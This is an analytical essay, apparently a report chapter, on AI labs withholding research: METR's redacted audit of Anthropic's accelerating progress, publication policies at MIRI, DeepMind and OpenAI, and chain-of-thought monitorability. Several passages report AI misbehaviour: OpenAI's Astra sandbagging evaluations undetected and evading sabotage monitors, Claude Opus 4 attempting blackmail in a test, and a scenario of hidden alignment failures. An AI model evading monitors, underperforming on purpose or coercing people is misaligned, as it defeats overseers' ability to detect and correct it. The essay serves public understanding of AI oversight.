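| METR, using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, an interpretation he thinks the unreleased models rule out. A careful member of the public could therefore have studied every available test score and still missed the acceleration.

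METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

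Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

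The employees' figure for their own work and METR's figure for Anthropic as a whole could both be right. As an invented example, suppose half the time needed to improve a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was. The company would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

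METR said its estimate might be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice. The METR staff who worked on the project still disagreed, although most accepted the doubling.

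METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield less for the same effort over time and AI progress depends heavily on more compute. Its change of mind is some evidence that METR wasn't looking to confirm what it already believed, though it doesn't prove that METR was right.

### What Anthropic took out

Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

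METR published its broad conclusions with a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

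METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal given the stakes. It said its report didn't let readers examine the evidence, compare it with what they knew from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions.

This matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. One honest auditor is probably enough to confirm that a number in a file matches the number in a press release, but when experts can read the same data in different ways, a second or third group might notice something METR missed.

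The public has the least information for checking claims about future progress. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so readers can't see the reasoning they would need to judge how reliable the forecast is.

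### The August report in two versions

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with a private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In public, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been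 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording wasn't clearly false, since the company believed the true figure was probably below two. But it left out how close to two the figure was and how unsure the company was. Those omissions matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives particular weight to AI that can compress two years of progress into one. From her reading of METR's report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi). The figure alone doesn't settle this, because the February version of the policy measures the two years at the 2018–2024 rate, while METR used Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

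Protecting methods is a poor explanation for this omission, because a rival would have learned almost nothing about Anthropic's methods from the sentence it kept private. A rival might have learned something about how fast Anthropic was moving, which could encourage a race, but Anthropic had already said publicly that the acceleration was significant.

An auditor who sees only the public draft of a company's safety report can find errors in it, but has no way to notice that the company left out a relevant doubt. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on more than the public draft. It examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that would help bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, then supplied more non-public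 evidence in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

### A roadmap for others

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions on the day METR published. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. But he argued that exactly what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that revealing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing, but thought it had chosen correctly, according to ETV Bharat. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

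An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose METR wanted to write, "Since June, AI agents have reduced the compute needed for training by 40%, mainly by testing changes to one part of the reinforcement learning." A reader who doubts that AI is accelerating research needs to know that agents achieved the 40% reduction, while a rival most wants to know which part of the training to change. Anthropic could remove only the last clause, which would give the public the main evidence and the rival only a hint.

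Leaving out what the agents changed doesn't work if the reader wants to know whether the gains will continue. The agents might have fixed a single mistake, which can only help once, or found a method that will keep producing improvements for years. The reader can't tell which without knowing what they changed, and a rival wants the same information. In a case like this, the passage that gives evidence of danger also helps others increase it.

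McCandlish's safety reason also gets stronger as research speeds up. If withholding a technique delays a rival by four months while the leading lab works at 1.9 times its old pace, the delay is worth nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. But outsiders also have more reason to demand the evidence when a lab moves that fast, because they have less time to correct a mistaken assurance.

Unlike the safety reason, the commercial reason would apply even if the technique were harmless. Anthropic gave both reasons together, so readers can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which it would have removed anyway. METR was free to say that its findings depended on redacted evidence, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic was justified in redacting it. A future agreement could let the auditor say, for each important redaction, whether it thinks publication would help other developers.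 That would reveal little and make the safety reason much easier to believe.

Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. thezvi also would have liked fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the report otherwise. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full version. McCandlish's main point still stands, because neither Brinsa nor thezvi shows that publishing the removed passages would have been safe. A subpoena, however, could let legislators study the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

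thezvi reads METR as hinting that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but that is another claim the public can't check. Redaction leaves people free to imagine that the missing pages support whatever they already believe.

### When less has to stay secret

METR had to hide much less in an earlier project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March.

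METR grouped its findings by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve the non-public evidence it wanted to use. METR stated that, apart from any exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

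The difference probably has a lot to do with what METR is trying to find out. To learn whether an agent would try to escape its restrictions, METR needs to watch what the agent does and know how the company monitors it. A competitor gains little from reading about that. But METR can't explain why Anthropic's research has sped up without studying compute, training efficiency and the experiments that worked, which are what a competitor most wants to know about. Four companies also each had some reason to avoid being the only one that hid its results.

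So the difficulty of disclosing research acceleration doesn't justify general secrecy about safety. A lab should be able to publish most of the evidence about how its agents behave and how well it monitors them. The main exception is a weakness that an attacker could exploit before the lab fixes it.

Outsiders can also find faults in an argument without seeing secret material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it hard to get accurate answers from surveys like this.

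A second fault was in the reasoning, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. Any careful reader could have raised this objection without knowing how the company trains its models. By November, METR believed that something very like this speedup was happening, with researchers using AI mainly as an assistant.

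The survey was harder to check. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey itself, the company's own tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic summarized the survey in the report, and METR already knew some of the other evidence from earlier work with the company. Publishing the questions and the number of respondents would have helped outsiders judge the survey without much helping a rival train a model.

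### Fears about models nobody else can use

Claims about unreleased models are among the hardest for outsiders to check, and by November 2026 labs had several such models. Axios reported that month that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased systems were too unsafe. The public couldn't try the models, and it couldn't easily judge the sources because it didn't know what they had seen.

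Anthropic has replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a lab can solve the problem by cancelling a release, but it also means Anthropic can't expect outsiders to be reassured merely because a model has no customers. An unreleased model that helps write code for its successor can still do damage, and fewer people will have tried to find its faults.

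METR's two reports from that autumn cover only part of this. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, before the company finished training Model 3 and Model 4. During its eleven weeks there, METR also saw test scores for newer models, but it used them to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a high score on a test of ability is not evidence that a model is safe.

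## Publishing safety research while withholding capability research

Outsiders would have less reason to object if labs withheld only the research that makes models more capable and published whatever makes them safer. OpenAI predicted roughly this approach in its Charter, and Anthropic adopted it as a working policy. But someone has to decide whether each result is safety or capability research, usually before anyone knows how others will use it.

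### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making them more efficient or improving reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish this work because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Alignment capabilities research develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science tests whether those methods work.

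Anthropic applied similar reasoning to products. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In 2023 the company gave only a safety reason for withholding capability research. It later told the Transparency Index that it was protecting its competitive advantages, and it gave both reasons for redacting METR's report in 2026. It still publishes a lot about its models' faults, so it has kept much of the original policy, but outsiders can no longer assume that everything it withholds is dangerous.

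Anthropic's own examples also show how the categories overlap. The company lists Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects answers using written principles, as alignment research. In the same document, it also cites Constitutional AI as an early example of AI speeding up AI development, because the method reduces the need for human feedback.

### MIRI's stricter policy

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the theory of making AI do what its designers intend, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI adopted the policy because it didn't trust itself to decide in advance which results to publish.

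In *2018 update: our new research directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate how hard it can be to tell which research is safe to publish. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so its inventor could have published it without helping anyone build a more powerful computer. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take many years to find out.

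Some of his other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas took time. Few machine-learning researchers had any use for its earlier theories. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be harmful, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms where they had agreed to share nothing. This is the researchers' own impression, and it doesn't show that they made more progress.

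Soares expected the policy to have significant drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to recruit, get less outside criticism and give donors less to judge it by. He thought MIRI could partly offset the recruiting problem but would mostly have to accept the other two.

He also pointed out that the risk of advancing capabilities matters less if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence that AI. MIRI's main safety reason for secrecy therefore gets weaker as AI approaches human level, whereas Sutskever's got stronger. AI systems that do research might now turn a theory into a better model much faster than people could in 2018, which would bring back some of the original worry.

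In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, and that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, and it has since published a lot, including the estimate of algorithmic progress mentioned earlier. It never released most of the private work, so outsiders can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, or whether critics would have found the programme's problems sooner if the work had been public.

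### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that nobody can easily write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score:

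chance that the person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, for example, the predicted chance is 88%. The original system then practises to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

In 2017, people had good reason to class reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research. In 2022, OpenAI reported in its InstructGPT paper that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. A model that does what its user wants is easier to control and much easier to sell, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have published the safety benefit while withholding the commercial one.

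Safety researchers still argue about whether the method helped. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research, because later techniques such as Constitutional AI depended on it. The company also argues that more honest models can assist with alignment research, and that developers invest more in safety when doing so improves their products.

Christiano argued in a 2023 review that training models with human feedback had a fairly small effect on the speed of AI progress. He thought companies could have made similar products by training models to imitate good answers, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. He was judging his own work, but his point about imitation is plausible because that technique was simple and already available. However, ChatGPT set off a commercial race, and if human feedback made that race start even a few months earlier,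 the harm to safety could have been considerable.

Publishing "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" may well have done more good than harm. But OpenAI and DeepMind could have predicted very little about its effects in 2017 by classifying it as safety research, because the experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games and the commercial use came years later.

### Looking inside a model

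Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They hope eventually to identify a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. Engineers could also use a better understanding of a model to make it more capable.

In their 2023 essay *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that whether to publish depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. They recommended that researchers publish low-risk work widely, but show work to a few trusted people first if it could greatly improve capabilities.

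The earlier race example gives a rough way to make this comparison. Suppose publishing a finding lets outsiders help shorten the leader's safety step by two months but brings the careless rival one month closer. The leader gains a month of spare time. If the safety step becomes only one month shorter and the rival gains two months, the leader loses a month. Nobody knows these figures when deciding whether to publish, so the trusted readers would have to guess.

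Interpretability has helped researchers design a new kind of model in at least one case. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, which are parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it last time. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this behaviour to learn why an alternative to the Transformer was worse at language. They designed a new architecture, H3, to fix the weakness, and in small models it came close to matching a Transformer at predicting text. Companies including AI21 Labs have used later designs from the same line of research in commercial models.

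There is much less evidence from frontier labs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an article from autumn 2026, judges that interpretability has taught researchers valuable things about how models work but has produced few practical ways to supervise them. This makes the safety benefit of publishing look smaller for now, but it may also mean the findings are hard to use for anything practical, including building stronger models. Labs rarely explain which discovery led to an improvement, so outsiders would probably not know if interpretability had helped.

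### When a design detail is safety information

Some method information matters for safety too, and the clearest example is whether a model reasons in text that people can read.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

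OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. It had found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This suggests that Astra attempts such misbehaviour less often, but a model better at hiding it could also receive fewer flags.

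The overview doesn't mention Astra's architecture, which the public learned about from a report in The Information earlier the same week. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped Transformer. An ordinary Transformer passes its calculations through a stack of layers once to produce each token. A reasoning model adds that token to its chain of thought and reads it back before continuing, so its longer reasoning has to go through text. A looped Transformer sends the calculations through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. The intermediate results are numbers, which researchers call "neuralese" because the model can use them but people can't read them.

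Looping is attractive because it saves money. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping can also shorten a model's chain of thought, which helps protect trade secrets by giving rivals less to copy through distillation, but can make the model harder to supervise.

OpenAI has said little about Astra's design. Pachocki called the reporting "confused," but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that he didn't deny Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra used recurrent depth. Pachocki promised to share more later.

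He did disclose, in a remark quoted by Understanding AI, that the depth of the calculations in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means roughly how many layers the information passes through before the model produces a token. The disclosure is useful because it suggests that Astra can't do vastly more consecutive hidden steps than a model from 2023, yet a rival can't reconstruct the design from it. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use the ratio to work out the range for Astra. A newer model may also accomplish far more in each step.

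Outsiders can partly check this by testing what Astra does without a chain of thought. One independent test found that its odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable succeeded on 10% of tasks, Astra would succeed on about 49%. The test measures how much reasoning Astra can do unseen, but it can't separate the effect of looping from that of greater general ability. Only OpenAI can easily separate the two, by training similar models with and without the loops.

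If looping is making monitoring harder, labs could agree to limit it. But if monitoring gets harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, as Pachocki expects, such a limit would help less and labs would need other ways to detect misbehaviour. The trend has continued since Astra's release. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

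Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Publishing the full design would make that easier. A lab could avoid most of this problem by disclosing whether its models reason between tokens, how much they do so, and how well its monitors still work, while keeping the training details private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would need careful technical specifications.

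Competing AI companies have been willing to disclose a simple fact about their designs when it clearly mattered for safety. For its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models had architectures that let them think in neuralese. All four said no, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author ran the project at METR.

OpenAI's answer doesn't necessarily conflict with the later reports. Astra may not have been among the models METR asked about, and OpenAI may not count a small amount of looping as neuralese. But an answer like this goes out of date whenever a company changes its design. Such answers would be more useful if the companies had agreed on a definition and promised to tell METR or the public when their answers changed.

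METR could ask about neuralese because researchers already knew it was a danger. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI, and it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The blogger recalls a friend comparing this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. If a lab releases only the details that people already recognise as relevant to safety, it may withhold details that would have revealed a new problem.

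### Safety research that stays inside

Labs also leave some clearly safety-focused research unpublished, often for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small or too specific to one company's systems to interest anyone else.

Labs also have self-interested reasons to withhold safety research. A finding that a model lies or cheats can embarrass the company that tested for it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. The report drew alarming headlines, though a less careful lab might never have discovered the behavior. A written record of a danger can also help someone who later sues the company over it.

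Safety techniques can also be worth money. Businesses pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, so a lab that finds a good way to prevent such deletions might keep it secret. Customers have less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, because everyone else would share the benefit. Labs are therefore most tempted to withhold techniques that prevent everyday failures, though some of those would probably reduce catastrophic risks too. Self-driving car companies have a similar incentive. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry for a 2025 study and found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

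Some evidence suggests that AI labs withhold safety research for commercial reasons, but it is weak. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. He also wrote that OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders assumed, and he didn't claim that it was hiding results for profit. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI, and that former staff thought it had become reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look bad. These accounts come from a few people and cover different kinds of research. Outsiders can't count the unpublished results or find out why each one stayed private.

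A dispute at OpenAI may make employees more cautious about talking to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. One, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which she said she did by mistake and reported within minutes.

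According to Understanding AI, OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The public can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, an employee who doesn't know exactly which safety details are confidential now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Labs can share some warnings with each other without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information. By then Amazon and Meta had also joined. The agreement covers weaknesses that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and capabilities that could cause serious harm, particularly through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

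Sharing warnings among Forum members is a sensible way to handle a flaw that an attacker could exploit before every lab has fixed it. It helps ordinary safety research much less, because a lab can report a dangerous capability to its competitors without giving them its best method for controlling it. Academics and labs outside the Forum don't receive the warnings. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how much members have to share or what happens if one of them stays silent.

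## Company profit and concentrated power as objections to secrecy

A lab that withholds research for safety reasons usually protects its income too, so critics suspect that safety is an excuse for guarding trade secrets. Others worry more about who will have control if only a few people understand the most powerful AI systems than about the labs' motives.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some generative AI papers was part of a wider tightening of the lab's publication rules. The Financial Times based its April 2025 report on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tougher internal review that came with the embargo as an attempt to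 stop competitors benefiting from the lab's research. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

DeepMind blocked some papers from publication, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily says DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile".

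One DeepMind researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

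Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, blamed commercial pressure for these rules in a January 2026 interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, so DeepMind doesn't seem to have used safety as an excuse. He called the loss of openness "a shame" but understandable. He also thought slower progress might be good, because society had a lot to sort out before AGI arrived. A policy DeepMind adopted for profit could therefore also improve safety, though that wasn't its purpose.

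That benefit may be small. People at leading labs usually told Albergotti that secrecy made little difference to progress, because staff moved between companies so quickly that the research might as well be published. Nolan reports that, according to the data company Zeki, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026.

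DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed to researchers leaving. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left directly because of the restrictions. But Nolan's sources also mentioned higher pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. If the rules did drive people out, some of the researchers whose papers DeepMind withheld may have gone to its competitors.

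### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

OpenAI gave both safety and commercial reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought of its o1 model in September 2024. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

OpenAI gave monitoring as one reason for hiding its model's raw chain of thought from customers. A company might read a model's reasoning to see whether the model is trying to manipulate a user. This only works if the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please customers. But reasoning without this training might contain things the company wouldn't want customers to read, so OpenAI showed them a summary written by a model and acknowledged that this had disadvantages.

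If millions of ChatGPT users could read the model's raw reasoning, their complaints about rude or alarming passages would push OpenAI to train the model not to produce them, which would also remove evidence of real problems. This is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every user, but a weaker reason to hide it from a researcher who has agreed to read it unfiltered.

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, as Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. A further step simplified the reasoning, removed unsafe passages and translated it into the user's language. OpenAI still hid the raw text, which a representative now said was hard to understand. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave a different reason on Reddit,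 writing that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation". He added that users wanted to see it and that OpenAI would look for a balance.

OpenAI later studied the monitoring it had mentioned. In March 2025 it proposed using the chain of thought to catch models that cheat on their tasks, since people can't realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also from OpenAI, introduced tests of how well such monitoring works and reported that it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. So OpenAI didn't make up the safety reason just for the announcement, but this research doesn't show whether that reason would have been enough without the commercial one.

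### Why a mixed motive doesn't refute the argument

Publishing a training method is risky if it would help a careless rival overtake a careful lab, even if the lab kept the method private to make money. Similarly, a pharmacist who locks up morphine protects valuable stock as well as the public, and her interest in the stock doesn't make the morphine any safer to leave on the counter.

A lab's motives matter more when the public can't check its claims. If a lab says a paper is too dangerous to release and nobody else has read it, the lab's financial interest is a good reason to doubt the claim. Motives also help predict when a lab will publish. Once the danger has passed, a lab that cares about safety should publish the method, while one that cares only about profit will wait until the method no longer has commercial value.

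The mere fact that a lab keeps something secret says little about its motive. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit, and that either sort of lab would hide its models' raw reasoning from customers 90% of the time. Learning that the lab hides it leaves the odds at 50–50. But suppose a safety-minded lab would let an outside auditor read the reasoning 80% of the time, and a profit-minded lab only 40%. If the auditor gets access, the chance that the lab is safety-minded rises to

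0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

These numbers are invented, but they show that a useful test must be based on something the two kinds of lab would do differently.

### Tests that separate safety from profit

One test of a lab's claim that it withholds a technical detail for safety is whether it also withholds the detail from auditors who have promised confidentiality. Auditors could leak it, so the lab may have a safety reason to limit how many see it, but the claim is harder to believe if the lab lets none see it.

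Another test of a lab's motive for secrecy is whether the withheld item would help a rival. This can't separate profit from the argument about races, because both are reasons to withhold a useful training method. But if the item would help neither a rival nor an attacker, the lab may be withholding it because it is embarrassing.

The most informative test of a lab's motives is whether it still withholds details or takes precautions when doing so costs it money overall. It also helps to check whether the lab changes its policy in response to new evidence of danger, which would suggest a safety motive, or in response to competitors, which would suggest a commercial one.

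| Test | OpenAI's hidden reasoning | DeepMind's delayed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can auditors see it? | Yes, at least since 2025, when METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning | Not publicly known |
| Would it help a rival? | Yes, as material for distillation | Yes for new techniques, hardly at all for unflattering comparisons |
| Does secrecy cost the lab money overall? | Probably not | Perhaps in lost staff, but it accepted this for a commercial gain |
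| What changed the policy? | A competitor that showed its model's reasoning | Competition over generative AI |

Hiding its models' reasoning created a problem for OpenAI. The engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the reasoning models performed poorly through the company's old developer interface, so it had to build a new one to work around the decision. But hiding the reasoning probably still helped OpenAI overall by making its models harder to copy, so a purely commercial lab might have done the same.

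A better test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it keeps its models' reasoning readable when a less readable design would cost less. With Astra, it reportedly moved some reasoning out of the text to save computing power, but limited this to keep the rest readable. That suggests OpenAI gave some weight to both monitoring and cost.

DeepMind's rules look mostly commercial. A paper showing that Gemini did badly on a test doesn't help a competitor learn how to train a model. Delaying a paper on a flaw in ChatGPT can be justified on safety grounds, because OpenAI might need time to fix it, but a wish not to seem hostile is not a safety reason. A safety embargo would also normally depend on the danger and end when someone had fixed the flaw or built a defence. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months, longer than the average four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, so some of the delayed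 techniques may have little commercial value left when they appear.

Even so, the race argument could justify withholding DeepMind's most useful techniques, but not the unflattering comparisons, which would have helped customers and safety researchers choose between models.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that a lab with entirely good motives could still do harm by working in secret. He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before 2030.

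He expected the lab that built AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to automate its own research. He estimated that labs were then announcing new frontier capabilities about three to nine months after they first had them. He thought they would wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down. He thought they would probably tell the White House, since a president who already knew would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

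Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo distinguished between alignment failures that leave the AI willing to be corrected and failures that make it try to hide them. Once an AI is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. He thought a small group in a hurry would most likely miss such a failure.

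If the group succeeded and the AI did what it was told, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They might intend to give it up, but he suggests they might also fear going on trial for their earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid it.

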